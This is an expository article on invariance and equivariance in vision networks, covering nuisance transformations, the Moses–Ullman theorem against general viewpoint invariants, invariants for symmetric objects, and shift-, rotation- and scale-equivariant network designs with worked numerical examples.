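# Invariance and Equivariance in Learned Vision Models: Viewpoint, Lighting, Scale and the Recovery of Size and Distance

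## What invariance and equivariance mean for a vision model

Computer vision systems extract information from images. Most are now neural networks, which are programs whose many adjustable numbers (the weights) are set by training on example images. Invariance and equivariance describe how a network's output responds when the image changes. An invariant output stays the same, while an equivariant output changes in a way that can be predicted from the change in the image.

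A photographer shoots a parked car with the same camera from 10 metres and from 30 metres, from the front and from the side, at noon and at dusk. Every photograph shows the same car, yet the pixel values differ almost everywhere. The car covers roughly nine times as much of the picture at 10 metres as at 30. The side view shows doors that the front view hides. At dusk the paint looks darker and the shadow is longer. A program that names objects should output "car" every time, while a program that decides when to brake needs the car's distance. Soatto (2011), in *Steps Toward a Theory of Visual Information*, attributes almost all the complexity of image data to factors that are irrelevant to the task.

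### Nuisances depend on the task

A nuisance transformation is a change to the image, such as a new viewpoint, size or lighting, that should not alter the answer to the task. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) define a nuisance n statistically, as something that affects the image x but carries no information about the answer y. They write this as I(y; n) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

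Under this definition, distance is a nuisance for recognizing cars only if near and far pictures are equally likely to show a car. If all the cars in a dataset are far away and all the pedestrians are close, distance predicts the label, and training will tend to produce a model that uses distance.

For braking, distance is the answer itself. The link between distance and the picture comes from the pinhole model, an idealised camera in which all light passes through a single point and lands on a flat image plane. Rays from the top and bottom of the car form one triangle in front of that point and a similar triangle behind it, which gives

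h = fH/Z

H is the car's true height and Z is its distance from the camera along the direction the camera points, both in metres. The car's height in the image, h, and the focal length, f, are in pixels. The focal length is the distance from the pinhole to the image plane, and it is the most important of the camera's internal parameters, or intrinsics. If f is 1,000 and the car is 1.5 metres tall, h is 150 pixels at 10 metres and 50 pixels at 30 metres.

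Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, write the same relation as Z = fH/h and apply it to obstacles on the road. Given the focal length f and the usual height H of a car, a program can calculate the car's distance Z from its height h in pixels. It needs H because a nearby toy car and a distant real car can have the same h.

Other properties of the scene also matter for some tasks and not for others. The angle from which the camera sees the car is irrelevant to naming it, but a driver needs that angle to predict which way the car will pull out. Soatto and Chiuso (2014), in *Visual Representations*, list viewpoint, partial occlusion (one thing hiding part of another), illumination and the camera's unknown calibration as possible nuisances, "depending on the task". For example, recognising a car doesn't require the focal length, which is part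 of the calibration, but converting pixels into metres with the pinhole relation does.

### Groups, orbits and the two definitions

The exact definitions apply most cleanly when the transformations form a group, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, list four requirements:

- Applying two members in a row has the same effect as some single member.
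- In a sequence of three, it makes no difference which neighbouring pair one combines first.
- One member leaves everything as it is.
- Every member has an inverse that undoes it.

Shifting an image by whole pixels is a simple case. Shifting it 5 pixels right and 2 down, then 3 left and 1 down, is the same as shifting it 2 right and 3 down once, and the opposite shift restores the original.

The orbit of an image is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce, and each image belongs to exactly one orbit. Zhao, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* with an image of a handwritten 4, whose orbit under rotation is the same 4 at every angle.

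Now write f for the model as a function from images to outputs (the letter is conventional and has nothing to do with focal length), x for an image and T for a transformation. The model is invariant if, for every T in the group and every image x,

f(Tx) = f(x)

If the photograph of the car shifts 5 pixels to the right, the label should still be "car". An invariant model gives the same output for every image in an orbit. A model that answers "car" to every picture also satisfies the formula, so Anselmi and colleagues add a second condition, selectivity, under which two images share an output only if they lie in the same orbit. Class labels cannot meet this condition and do not need to, because two different cars lie in different orbits but should still share a label.

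The group also has to suit the task. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a digit reader that is invariant to all rotations cannot tell the two apart.

When the group does fit, invariance reduces the amount of training data needed. Anselmi and colleagues calculate this reduction for an object that fills a window of k × k pixels on the plain background of a p × p image. If the object can be anywhere, a learner limited to linear rules needs a number of examples proportional to p². If the object is already centred in every image, the number is proportional to k². For an object 20 pixels wide in an image 200 pixels wide, that is a hundredfold difference.

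Equivariance has a similar formula, which Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, state for the layers of a network:

f(Tx) = T′f(x)

A model is equivariant to a transformation T if applying T to the image and then running the model gives the same result as running the model and then applying a matching transformation T′ to its output. For example, a detector may draw a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the object it has found. If the object moves 5 pixels to the right, the box should too. Here T moves the pixels, and T′ adds 5 to the box's horizontal coordinates.

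T′ can be very different from T. Zhao and colleagues mention optical flow, a map of small arrows that show how each point in a video is moving. When the video turns by 90 degrees, each arrow has to move to a new place and also turn by 90 degrees. If the model estimates distance instead, and the camera moves from 30 metres away from the car to 10, the car's image grows threefold and the correct answer falls to a third, so T′ is division by three.

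If T′ does nothing, the second formula becomes the first, so invariance is a special case of equivariance. But as *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) explains, many researchers contrast the two terms, to stress that one can still recover the transformation from an equivariant output. In *Hierarchical Invariance for Robust and Interpretable Vision Tasks at Larger Scales*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use "equivariance" only when T′ and T are the same, and "covariance" for the general case. Cohen and Welling's formula lets T′ and T differ, which is more convenient for vision, where the output is often a box or a number that T could not act on.

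Real models satisfy either formula only approximately. To measure a model's deviation, Zhao and colleagues move an image along its orbit, transform the correct answer to match, and plot the model's error at each point. A perfectly equivariant model gives a flat line. They imagine two detectors of people crossing the street, where the one with the slightly better average score does worse when the person is at the edge of the picture. This weakness is visible in the plot but not in the average.

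### Three kinds of change

Shifts, rotations and resizing of the image plane act on the pixels alone, so software can compute the result from the photograph without knowing anything about the scene. These transformations form groups on an ideal picture without borders, but the borders of a real picture can make them impossible to undo fully. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction* gives the example of an image rotated through an arbitrary angle. Rotating it back does not fully restore it, because parts of it have fallen outside the frame. Cropping followed by resizing does not fit the group framework even in theory.

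Turning the car or walking around it is different, because new surfaces come into view and others disappear. Rotations of a solid object form a group, but they act on the object, not on the photograph. Photographed from straight ahead, a car and a life-size cardboard print of its front could match almost pixel for pixel. After each is given a quarter turn, one photograph shows the side of a car and the other shows a thin strip of cardboard. No fixed rule for rearranging pixels could produce both results from the same starting picture.

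Howell, Klee and colleagues (2023) state in *Equivariant Single View Pose Prediction Via Induced and Restricted Representations* that three-dimensional rotations have no natural action on a two-dimensional image, apart from those that keep the image plane in place. According to Soatto and Chiuso, the way an image deforms when the viewpoint changes depends on the shape of the scene, which a single image does not determine. Soatto also argues that processing passively received images cannot in general recover surfaces hidden by an occlusion, but a camera that can move around the obstacle can.

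Small changes of view are easier to handle. If the camera's direction changes slightly, the image of a small patch of the car's surface shrinks or stretches by different amounts in different directions. Lindeberg (2012), in *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields*, models this with an affine transformation, a combination of shifting, rotating, stretching and shearing. *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (2025) uses the same approximation for changes in viewing direction and uniform scaling for changes in distance.

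Both are first-order approximations, accurate for small patches and worse over larger ones. Under the pinhole relation, if the camera approaches the front of the car from 30 metres to 10, the bumper grows by a factor of 3 in the image. The rear window, say 4 metres further back, goes from 34 metres away to 14 and grows by a factor of only about 2.4. Approaching a car is therefore only approximately the same as enlarging its photograph.

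A change in lighting alters pixel values without moving surfaces in the image. Lindeberg's model multiplies the brightness of a region by a constant, which is roughly what happens when a car rolls into the shade. Soatto and Chiuso allow any continuous change that preserves the order of the values, so the brighter of two pixels stays brighter, but they call even this a crude approximation. The order can reverse in the dusk photograph, because a low sun can light a car door that was in shadow at noon while a building shades its roof.

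### Encoders, readouts and augmentation

Engineers usually divide a vision network into an encoder, which turns the image into numerical features, and a readout, which turns the features into an answer. The readout can be very small. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes tests in which the encoder's weights stay frozen and training adjusts little more than one linear layer on top, in one test to classify what each part of the image shows and in another to estimate depth. *Towards Data-Efficient Video Pre-training with Frozen Image Foundation Models* (2026) describes a readout that averages the encoder's features for a video frame and feeds the average into a small network, which outputs three numbers for the camera's change of position and six for its rotation.

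The same encoder can therefore be used for a task that should ignore distance and for one that must estimate it, as long as its features still encode distance. If the features are identical for the car at 10 metres and at 30, every readout will give the same output for both.

A convolutional network, one of two common encoder designs, slides small filters, each a grid of learned weights, across the image and records a weighted sum at every position. Because the weights are the same everywhere, shifting the input shifts the output. For example, if a row of pixels is 0 0 5 5 0 0 0 0 and a filter subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left, the output is 0 0 5 0 −5 0 0 0. If the bright patch moves two places to the right, the output becomes 0 0 0 0 5 0 −5 0, which is the same pattern moved two places to the right. Cohen and Welling note that this property, called equivariance, holds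 except for effects at the edges.

A later step that keeps only the largest value returns 5 in both cases, so it is invariant. The order of the two steps matters. Cohen and Welling consider equivariance more useful inside a network, because invariant features don't show whether an object's parts are arranged correctly. For example, a wheel detector that outputs only "wheel present" can't help check whether the wheels are under the car.

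A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list with information from all the others, weighted according to their contents. *PMT* (2026) describes it as the dominant encoder in modern computer vision. The patch boundaries stay fixed when the picture shifts by a pixel or two, so the design does not guarantee the exact shift equivariance of a convolution.

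Training can supply some of the invariance that a model's design lacks. Augmentation trains a model on transformed copies of images that keep their original labels, and *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (2018) describes it as a popular way of dealing with nuisance factors. For the parked car, one might add shifted, darkened and enlarged copies, all labelled "car". The method assumes that the label is still correct after the transformation, which again depends on the task. If the label is "30 metres" and the copy is three times as large, the label is wrong, because a car that fills 150 pixels is 10 metres away from the camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

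## Why no feature of a single image ignores every change of viewpoint

No fixed rule for rearranging pixels can predict how a car's photograph changes when the car turns. Moses and Ullman (1992), in *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes*, proved that if a function of a single image gives the same value to all views of an object, for every possible object, then it gives the same value to everything. So no measurement of a photograph, such as a combination of angles and ratios of lengths, can distinguish a car from a chair if it must also stay the same across all views of every possible object.

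### What the theorem assumes

The objects in the theorem are sets of points in space, like the lamps of a car at night when nothing else is visible. An image is a pattern of dots without colour or brightness. Every point appears in every image, although two points merge into one dot when they line up with the camera.

The camera model is scaled orthographic projection, which projects each point onto the image plane along parallel rays and then scales the whole image by a single factor. Unlike a pinhole camera, it does not enlarge the nearer parts of an object relative to the farther ones. The model is a reasonable approximation when the object is far away compared with its own depth.

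The function f takes an image and returns a number. Moses and Ullman require f to return the same number for all images of the same object. This is the invariance condition f(Tx) = f(x), where T now moves the camera.

### The proof

If two different objects share even one image, f has the same value for every view of both. Since f receives only the image, it returns one value for the shared image, and because f is invariant, it returns that value for every other view of either object.

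Two objects that differ in a single point always share an image. When the objects are placed so that their common points coincide, the shared image is the view along the straight line through the two positions of the remaining point, because both positions fall on the same dot in that view.

In the following example, A and B each have three lamps, and C is a mixture of the two. Coordinates (x, y, z) are in metres.

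| Object | Lamp 1 | Lamp 2 | Lamp 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 3) | (0, 1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 3) | (4, 1, 0) |

A and C differ only in lamp 2, which is 3 metres further along the z axis in C. A camera looking along that axis records only x and y, so both objects appear as dots at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). C and B differ only in lamp 3, by 4 metres along the x axis. A camera looking along the x axis records only y and z, so both objects appear as dots at (0, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 0). Therefore f(A) = f(C) = f(B).

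But A and B have different shapes. A's lamps are 1, 2 and about 2.2 metres apart, while B's form a nearly equilateral triangle with sides of about 3.6, 3.7 and 4.1 metres.

The same procedure links any two objects with the same number of points. If a car and a chair consist of 100 points each, we can replace the car's points with the chair's one at a time. After 40 replacements, the object has 40 points from the chair and 60 from the car. Such mixed objects don't occur in practice, but the theorem covers all point objects, so f must be invariant for them too. Each replacement leaves the value of f unchanged, so f has the same value for the car and the chair.

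If one object has more points than the other, we can add a point to the one with fewer, directly behind an existing point. The image from the front doesn't change, so the value of f stays the same. Every pattern of dots is an image of some object, so f must be constant over all images.

*Recognizing 3-D Objects Using 2-D Images* (Jacobs, 1992) reports that two proofs that no feature of a single image ignores every change of viewpoint appeared at the same time, one by Clemens and Jacobs and the other by Burns, Weiss and Riseman. Moses and Ullman later found a proof independently. Clemens and Jacobs start with objects of four points. Any four points look like the corners of a parallelogram from some direction, and a flat square can be tilted to produce the same parallelogram. Every four-point object therefore shares an image with the square, so a feature that ignored every change of viewpoint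 would have the same value for all of them.

The theorem holds under true perspective as well as for the simplified camera. Jacobs points out that the one-point replacement still works under perspective if the camera is on the line through the point's two positions. *View variation of point-set and line-segment features* (Burns, Weiss and Riseman, 1993) establishes that no general invariants exist for any number of points, under true perspective or the simpler projections.

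### Errors, near misses and brightness

Exact invariance is a strict requirement for a recognition system, and even people don't meet it. They can mistake a cube seen from one corner for a flat hexagon. Moses and Ullman therefore allow f to be wrong from some viewing directions. For each object, they consider all the directions from which f is wrong about that object or any sufficiently similar one. If these make up less than about 14% of all directions, f must still be constant.

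Errors complicate the proof because two objects that differ in one point may share an image from only a tiny set of viewing directions, and f could be wrong in exactly those. For functions that err in a vanishingly small share of cases, Jacobs solves this by linking the two objects through a third. This works because, with negligible exceptions, each of the two shares error-free images with almost all the other objects that differ from it only in that point. Moses and Ullman allow far more errors, but they must also assume that f is wrong in similar directions for similar objects. Their result does not settle what a function could do if it were wrong more often than they allow.

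Relaxing the requirement by letting f vary within a small interval across views of the same object does not help either. If the intervals of different objects never overlap, replacing each interval with a single number gives an exactly invariant function, which must be constant. If two intervals overlap, images whose values fall in the overlap could belong to either object. Moses and Ullman count these images as errors, and the 14% result applies.

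Restricting the class to objects that resemble each other does not help either. Suppose all faces lie within a certain distance of an average face, and a function has to be invariant only for objects within that distance. The function would still be constant across those objects, because the chain from one face to another can run through the average. Replacing the first face's points one at a time with those of the average only brings it closer to the average, so it never leaves the class. Replacing the average's points one at a time with those of the second face completes the chain, and it stays within the class for the same reason.

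Brightness does not rescue the general case. In a further version of the theorem, Moses and Ullman turn each point into a small matte patch that faces in some direction and reflects some fraction of the light. Now f can use the grey level of each patch, but it has to ignore changes in lighting as well as viewpoint, and every two objects are still linked. (A separate theorem covers changes of lighting alone.)

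If the lighting stays fixed, however, useful invariants exist. A matte surface looks equally bright from every direction, so a feature can respond to the paint on an object and ignore its shape. *Features for Recognition* (Vedaldi and Soatto, 2005) shows that features can be invariant to viewpoint even when the scene isn't flat, but that any such feature "necessarily sacrifices shape information". It might separate a yellow taxi from a black one, but it couldn't use shape to tell a yellow taxi from a yellow sofa. The paper also shows that shape becomes informative again if the features keep the effects of viewpoint and the system allows for them later, when it compares images.

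Moses and Ullman say that the theorem applies directly to contours and surfaces only if the function treats them as sets of points. They add that many recognition systems begin by finding special points in the image, which usually correspond to fixed points on the object.

### Invariants for restricted classes

The chain from car to chair passes through objects that are part car and part chair. If f only has to be invariant for a class that excludes such mixtures, the class may contain no chain from car to chair. Moses and Ullman divide a class into groups, putting two objects in the same group if a chain inside the class connects them. An invariant function must have the same value for every object in a group, but it can have different values for different groups.

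Bilaterally symmetric objects, whose left and right halves mirror each other, show how this works. Let the mirror plane be x = 0. Each point (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) then has a partner at (−xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ). After the object rotates and the image is at scale s, the horizontal positions of the two points in the image are

s(r₁₁xᵢ + r₁₂yᵢ + r₁₃zᵢ) and s(−r₁₁xᵢ + r₁₂yᵢ + r₁₃zᵢ)

where r₁₁, r₁₂ and r₁₃ are the numbers in the first row of the rotation matrix. The y and z terms are the same for both points, so they cancel when one position is subtracted from the other, leaving a separation of 2sr₁₁xᵢ. Every pair has the same factor 2sr₁₁. Dividing the separation of pair i by that of pair 1 removes this factor and leaves xᵢ/x₁, which depends only on the object.

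For example, suppose a car's headlamps are 1.5 metres apart and its wing mirrors 2 metres apart, and the scale is 50 pixels per metre. From straight ahead, the separations in the image are 75 and 100 pixels. If the car turns by 60 degrees, r₁₁ falls from 1 to 0.5, and the separations become 37.5 and 50 pixels. Their ratio is 0.75 in both views. The ratio is undefined only when the car is exactly side-on, because both separations are then zero.

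Moses and Ullman show that a function that is invariant for all symmetric objects can use only the information in these ratios. If both headlamps are moved forward by the same amount, as if the car had a longer bonnet, the car is still symmetric and, under this projection, looks the same as before from straight ahead. Because the two cars share an image, the function must give them the same value.

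This limit depends on including the view from straight ahead. In *When is it Possible to Identify 3D Objects From Single Images*, Basri and Moses (1999) call a class of objects identifiable if at least some images could come from only one object in it, and they call the remaining views degenerate. For symmetric objects, the degenerate views are those in the mirror plane, such as straight ahead, and the one at right angles to it. Because each half of the object is the mirror image of the other, any other photograph in effect contains two views of the same half. Two views are enough to reconstruct its shape, much as a pair of eyes does. From straight ahead the two views are identical, so the second adds no information.

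Basri and Moses use affine projection, which also allows the object to stretch and shear before the camera records it. They therefore count an object and its uniformly stretched copy as the same, and what they recover is less than the true shape. Within that framework they work out which classes are identifiable:

| Class of objects | Views that identify the object |
|---|---|
| All sets of n points | None |
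| A finite list of known objects | All but a finite number |
| The same parts, placed differently in each object | None |
| The same parts, stretched by different amounts along three fixed directions | Almost all |
| Two copies of a part, related differently in each object | None |
| Two copies of a part, related in the same way in every object, as in mirror symmetry | Almost all, for most such relations |
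| Weighted sums of a few independent prototype objects | All |

Basri and Moses construct a class of hammers with identical handles and differently distorted heads. From any direction, infinitely many of these hammers look exactly the same, so a single image is not enough to identify one. If the heads can only grow or stretch along three fixed directions, the hammers can be told apart from almost every view.

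The last row of the table and the result about faces near an average concern different classes of faces, so they don't contradict each other. A face of 100 points that only has to stay near the average can vary in 300 independent ways, since each point can move in three directions, whereas a weighted sum of ten prototype faces has only ten numbers to vary. Assuming that faces resemble an average is too weak to guarantee a feature that ignores viewpoint, but assuming that they differ in a few known ways can be enough.

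Rothwell, Forsyth and colleagues (1993), in *Extracting projective structure from single perspective views of 3D point sets*, accept the general theorem but object that researchers have often misread it as showing that no three-dimensional structure has invariants. They derive invariants under perspective for the corners of polyhedra (solids with flat faces) and for a class of objects that includes bilaterally symmetric ones, and they compute examples from real images. Moses and Ullman had themselves presented symmetric objects as a class with a useful invariant.

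Some features are informative without being exact invariants. Under scaled orthographic projection, parallel lines in the scene always appear parallel in the image, while non-parallel lines appear parallel only from rare viewing directions. Parallel lines in an image are therefore good evidence of parallel lines in the scene. But Jacobs argues that objects made of points have infinitely many such properties, and that each is valuable only under specific assumptions about which objects the system will encounter.

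### What this means for a trained network

Moses and Ullman call a recognition scheme model-based if the function it produces depends on the objects it has to recognise. Their definition includes a network that Poggio and Edelman trained in 1990 to recognise three-dimensional objects. It also includes modern networks, because their weights depend on the images they are trained on. A network can therefore recognise many objects from many directions without contradicting the theorem, but it cannot do so for every possible object.

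The car and its life-size cardboard print can look the same from straight ahead, so a network that outputs "car" for the real car from every side will also output "car" for the print from the front. To be invariant for the print as well, it would have to output "car" for the thin strip visible when the print is side-on. Otherwise, its output for the print changes with the viewpoint. No training method can avoid both outcomes, because the two front views contain the same information.

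Training does influence which objects the network gets wrong. Basri and Moses leave aside systems that choose the most likely object when an image is ambiguous, but classifiers trained on labelled images tend to do roughly that. If nearly all the front views in the training data come from real cars, "car" is the best answer to a front view. That is no longer the best answer if the network is used somewhere with many cardboard cars.

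Something similar applies to a new object that the network has seen from only one side. Networks can recognise some objects in unfamiliar poses, which the theorem permits if the objects vary in ways that training has covered. Basri and Moses showed what can happen when the assumption is wrong. They marked points by hand on a photograph of a chair and reconstructed its shape by assuming the chair was symmetric. The result matched two further photographs of the chair from other positions. When they instead assumed that one half was a copy of the other, rotated by 60 degrees, the reconstruction fit the first photograph just as well but matched the other two poorly.

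It was impossible to tell from the first photograph which assumption was correct. A system could choose the right assumption if it had the object's class, but invariants cannot identify both the class and the individual object. Basri and Moses point out that such invariants would together distinguish all objects, which the general theorem rules out. In practice, a short list of common classes or other clues to the class may be enough. A network trained mostly on symmetric vehicles could make the chair experiment's mistake with a crane whose cab is on one side, and the mistake might not be detectable from a single photograph.

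Adding objects to the class can also destroy an invariant. Jacobs gives an exact case for objects of five points, using a projection that allows some extra distortion. The first three points define a plane, and an invariant exists only if the ratio of the other two points' heights above that plane is the same for every object in the class. A single object with a different ratio shares an image with each of the others, so f must have the same value for all of them. Invariants for six-point objects are less fragile, and substantial collections of these objects can have one.

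All these results concern single images. Basri and Moses mention recognition from two or more views as an alternative to restricting the class of objects. A second photograph of the cardboard car, taken from the side, would be enough to distinguish it from a real car.

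## Networks with shift, rotation and scale symmetry built in

Shifting, rotating or enlarging an image moves its pixels in a known way whatever the scene contains, which is not true of changing the viewpoint. A designer can therefore build the right response into a network's calculations, so that it holds for any weights.

### Shifts and subsampling

Convolution is the most familiar example. If I(q) is the brightness of the image at pixel q and ψ is a filter, the output at position p is

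[I ⋆ ψ](p) = Σ_q I(q) ψ(q − p)

When the image shifts by t, pixel q holds the value I(q − t), and the output at p becomes

Σ_q I(q − t) ψ(q − p) = Σ_q I(q) ψ(q − (p − t))

The right-hand side is the original output at p − t, so the whole output has shifted by t, as Cohen and Welling prove.

Most convolutional networks also shrink their grids of features to save computation, and this breaks the shift symmetry. A common method is max pooling with stride 2, which divides the values into pairs and keeps the larger of each pair. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) applies it to the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. The pairs are (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the result is 0 1 0 1. If the row shifts one place to the left, with the first value moving to the end, every pair contains a 0 and a 1, so the result is 1 1 1 1, which is not a shifted version of 0 1 0 1.

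Zhang separates max pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second value:

| Step | Original | Shifted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Larger of each value and its right-hand neighbour | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Every second value (ordinary max pooling) | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Every second value, after blurring | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |

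The second row of the table is still equivariant, so discarding values breaks the equivariance. The pattern in that row changes too quickly for a grid with half as many points to capture, and the values that remain depend on where the coarser grid's points fall. This is aliasing, the effect that makes wheels appear to spin backwards in films.

The standard remedy in signal processing is anti-aliasing, which means blurring the signal before discarding values. In the last row, each value is first replaced by a weighted average of itself (weight ½) and its two neighbours (¼ each). This reduces the largest difference between the two outputs from 1 to 0.25.

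Without blurring, a network with one stride-2 downsampling step is still equivariant to shifts by multiples of 2 pixels, and each further step doubles that number. The VGG network that Zhang examined has five, so it is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports a similar periodic pattern in VGG-based networks, with accuracy peaking when the shift lined up with the pooling stride.

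Zhang tested blurring on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, blurring raised the share of images that received the same label under two different shifts by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the strength of the blur. Doubling the number of layers raised that share by only 0.6 points. Blurring also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

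But the blurred outputs in the table still differ. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) tested anti-aliased networks on images unlike their training data and found that a one-pixel shift could still change the top answer up to 20% of the time.

Another solution is to choose the sampling grid based on the data. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method by Chaman and Dokmanic that compares the possible grids and keeps the one with the largest values overall. In the table's second row, the original's values in odd positions sum to 2 and those in even positions sum to 4, so the method keeps 1 1 1 1. In the shifted copy, the two sets swap positions, and the method still keeps 1 1 1 1.

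That deals with shifts by whole pixels. For shifts by a fraction of a pixel, the activation functions between convolutions can also cause aliasing. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) lists remedies that include using smoother functions and applying them at a higher resolution.

### Quarter-turns and group convolution

Ordinary convolution is not equivariant to rotation, because a filter that responds to horizontal edges will miss the same edges once they are vertical. Cohen and Welling's group convolution applies each filter in four orientations as well as at every position. If g is a combination of a shift and some number of quarter-turns, the first layer computes

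[I ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_q I(q) ψ(g⁻¹q)

When g is a pure shift by p, g⁻¹q is q − p, and the formula is ordinary convolution. When g includes a quarter-turn, the formula uses a rotated copy of the filter.

A 2 × 2 filter with weights 1 1 in the top row and −1 −1 in the bottom row subtracts the sum of the bottom two pixels from the sum of the top two. If an image patch has 5 5 above 0 0, a quarter-turn anticlockwise changes it to 5 0 above 5 0.

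| Orientation of the filter | Original patch | Turned patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (top minus bottom) | 10 | 0 |
| 90° (left minus right) | 0 | 10 |
| 180° (bottom minus top) | −10 | 0 |
| 270° (right minus left) | 0 | −10 |

Turning the patch moves each response one place down the list, and the last returns to the top. This reordering is the T′ in the equivariance formula. For a whole image, the layer produces four grids of responses. Turning the image turns each grid and moves it into the next grid's place.

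Later layers take these four grids as input, so their filters need weights for orientations as well as positions. With F for the previous layer's output and h for a position and orientation, the formula becomes

[F ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h F(h) ψ(g⁻¹h)

The proof of equivariance uses the same substitution as the proof for shifts. A filter in the second layer can combine a horizontal edge with a vertical one to its right, and so detect a corner in any of the four orientations.

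Many networks next apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. It acts on each response separately, so it preserves the pattern. Taking the largest of the four responses gives 10 for both patches, which makes the output invariant. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) leaves this step until the last layer, where the network can produce either a single invariant label for a tissue image or a map of labels that turns with the image.

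Delaying the step that makes features invariant preserves information about how an object's parts are arranged. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (King, Mixon and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which making features invariant too early reduced performance.

The same method works for other small groups. Adding mirror images gives eight responses instead of four, and colour-equivariant layers apply the method to hue shifts. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the group.

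### Steerable filters for other angles

Rotating a square image by 90 degrees moves every pixel exactly onto a pixel position, but rotating it by 30 degrees does not. Storing a copy of each filter for every possible angle is also impossible. Steerable filters don't need these copies, because a network can calculate the response at any angle from the responses of a few fixed filters.

The simplest case uses two filters, one measuring how quickly brightness rises from left to right and the other from bottom to top. If they return 3 and 4, the slope in direction α is 3 cos α + 4 sin α, which is greatest at about 53 degrees, where it equals 5. The two responses are the components of an arrow of length 5 pointing in that direction. If the image turns by 30 degrees, the arrow turns with it and keeps its length.

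Karella, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal*, use a more general family of filters,

ψ_k(r, θ) = R(r) e^{ikθ}

Here r is the distance from the filter's centre, θ is the angle around it, and the pattern repeats k times in a full circle. Each response m_k is a complex number, so, like the arrow, it has a size and an angle. Turning the image by α multiplies m_k by e^{ikα}, so its size stays the same and its angle advances by kα. The two slope filters correspond to k = 1.

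The sizes are therefore invariant, but they leave out the patterns' relative orientations. Karella and colleagues recover these from the angles θ_k of the responses. When the image turns by α, θ_k increases by kα and θ₁ by α, so the difference θ_k − kθ₁ does not change. Combining these differences with the sizes discards only the patch's overall orientation. Layers built this way matched or exceeded the accuracy of other equivariant networks while using less computation. This suggests that early invariance does less harm when it discards little information.

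On real images, steerable filters are exact except for errors introduced by the pixel grid. Subsampling adds to those errors here too. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) found that discarding values without blurring raised the equivariance error in a rotation-equivariant network by 62%, from 0.134 to 0.217. Blurring before subsampling reduced the error to 0.153.

### Scale, resolution and borders

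A filter that fits the whole of a parked car at 30 metres covers only part of it at 10 metres. *Scale equivariance in CNNs with vector fields* (2018) therefore applies each filter at several scales and, at each position, keeps the strongest response and the scale that produced it. The strength of the response is invariant to the car's apparent size, but the recorded scale is equivariant and changes with that size, so a detector could use it to estimate distance.

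If each scale is twice the one before, doubling an object's size shifts its response by one step along an extra axis for scale. The car's threefold growth is a shift of about 1.6 steps, so its best match falls between two stored scales.

The extra scale axis has ends, just as an image has borders. *Scaling-Translation-Equivariant Networks with Decomposed Convolutional Filters* (2019) points out that limiting the axis to a finite range breaks the exact symmetry. Filling the missing scales with zeros worsens the problem because the zeros affect later layers. The paper instead repeats the last available scale at one end of the range.

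*Scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (2020) describes the same problem for the maximum over scales. If an object grows or shrinks enough, its strongest response moves outside the range of scales the network covers, and the maximum comes from a different response.

*Deep Scale-spaces* (2019) limits the spread of errors from the ends of the scale range by using filters that combine at most two neighbouring scales, and alternating them with filters that use only one. The single-scale filters don't spread these errors, but they can't compare sizes, so the network loses some expressive power.

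Resolution sets another limit. At 300 metres, the car is 5 pixels tall, and no filter can recover the door handles. Shrinking a digital image loses detail that enlarging it cannot restore, so these changes of size do not form a group. *Deep Scale-spaces* therefore uses a weaker structure that does not require an inverse.

*Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks* (2019) measured the error in networks with random weights. This error was not much above 6% in networks with 50 layers, but it increased when the image shrank by more than a factor of 16.

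### Transforming the input to a standard pose

Canonicalisation transforms the image before it reaches the network and leaves the network itself unchanged. Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Training or Architecture?*, rotate each image until its average brightness gradient, the direction in which it becomes brighter overall, points upwards. All rotated versions of an image then produce the same input, so any network that follows is invariant to rotation.

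The group can be infinite, since the method calculates the required angle directly. It fails if the average gradient is zero, because the average then has no direction.

Gandikota and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, rotating the test images in one-degree steps. Under the strictest measure, a network had to classify an image correctly at every angle.

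| Method | Upright images (%) | Average over all angles (%) | Correct at every angle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.98 | 40.06 | 1.31 |
| Augmentation with rotated copies | 85.54 | 75.99 | 44.71 |
| Canonicalisation | 87.99 | 84.12 | 68.60 |
| Canonicalisation and augmentation | 85.40 | 81.82 | 71.09 |

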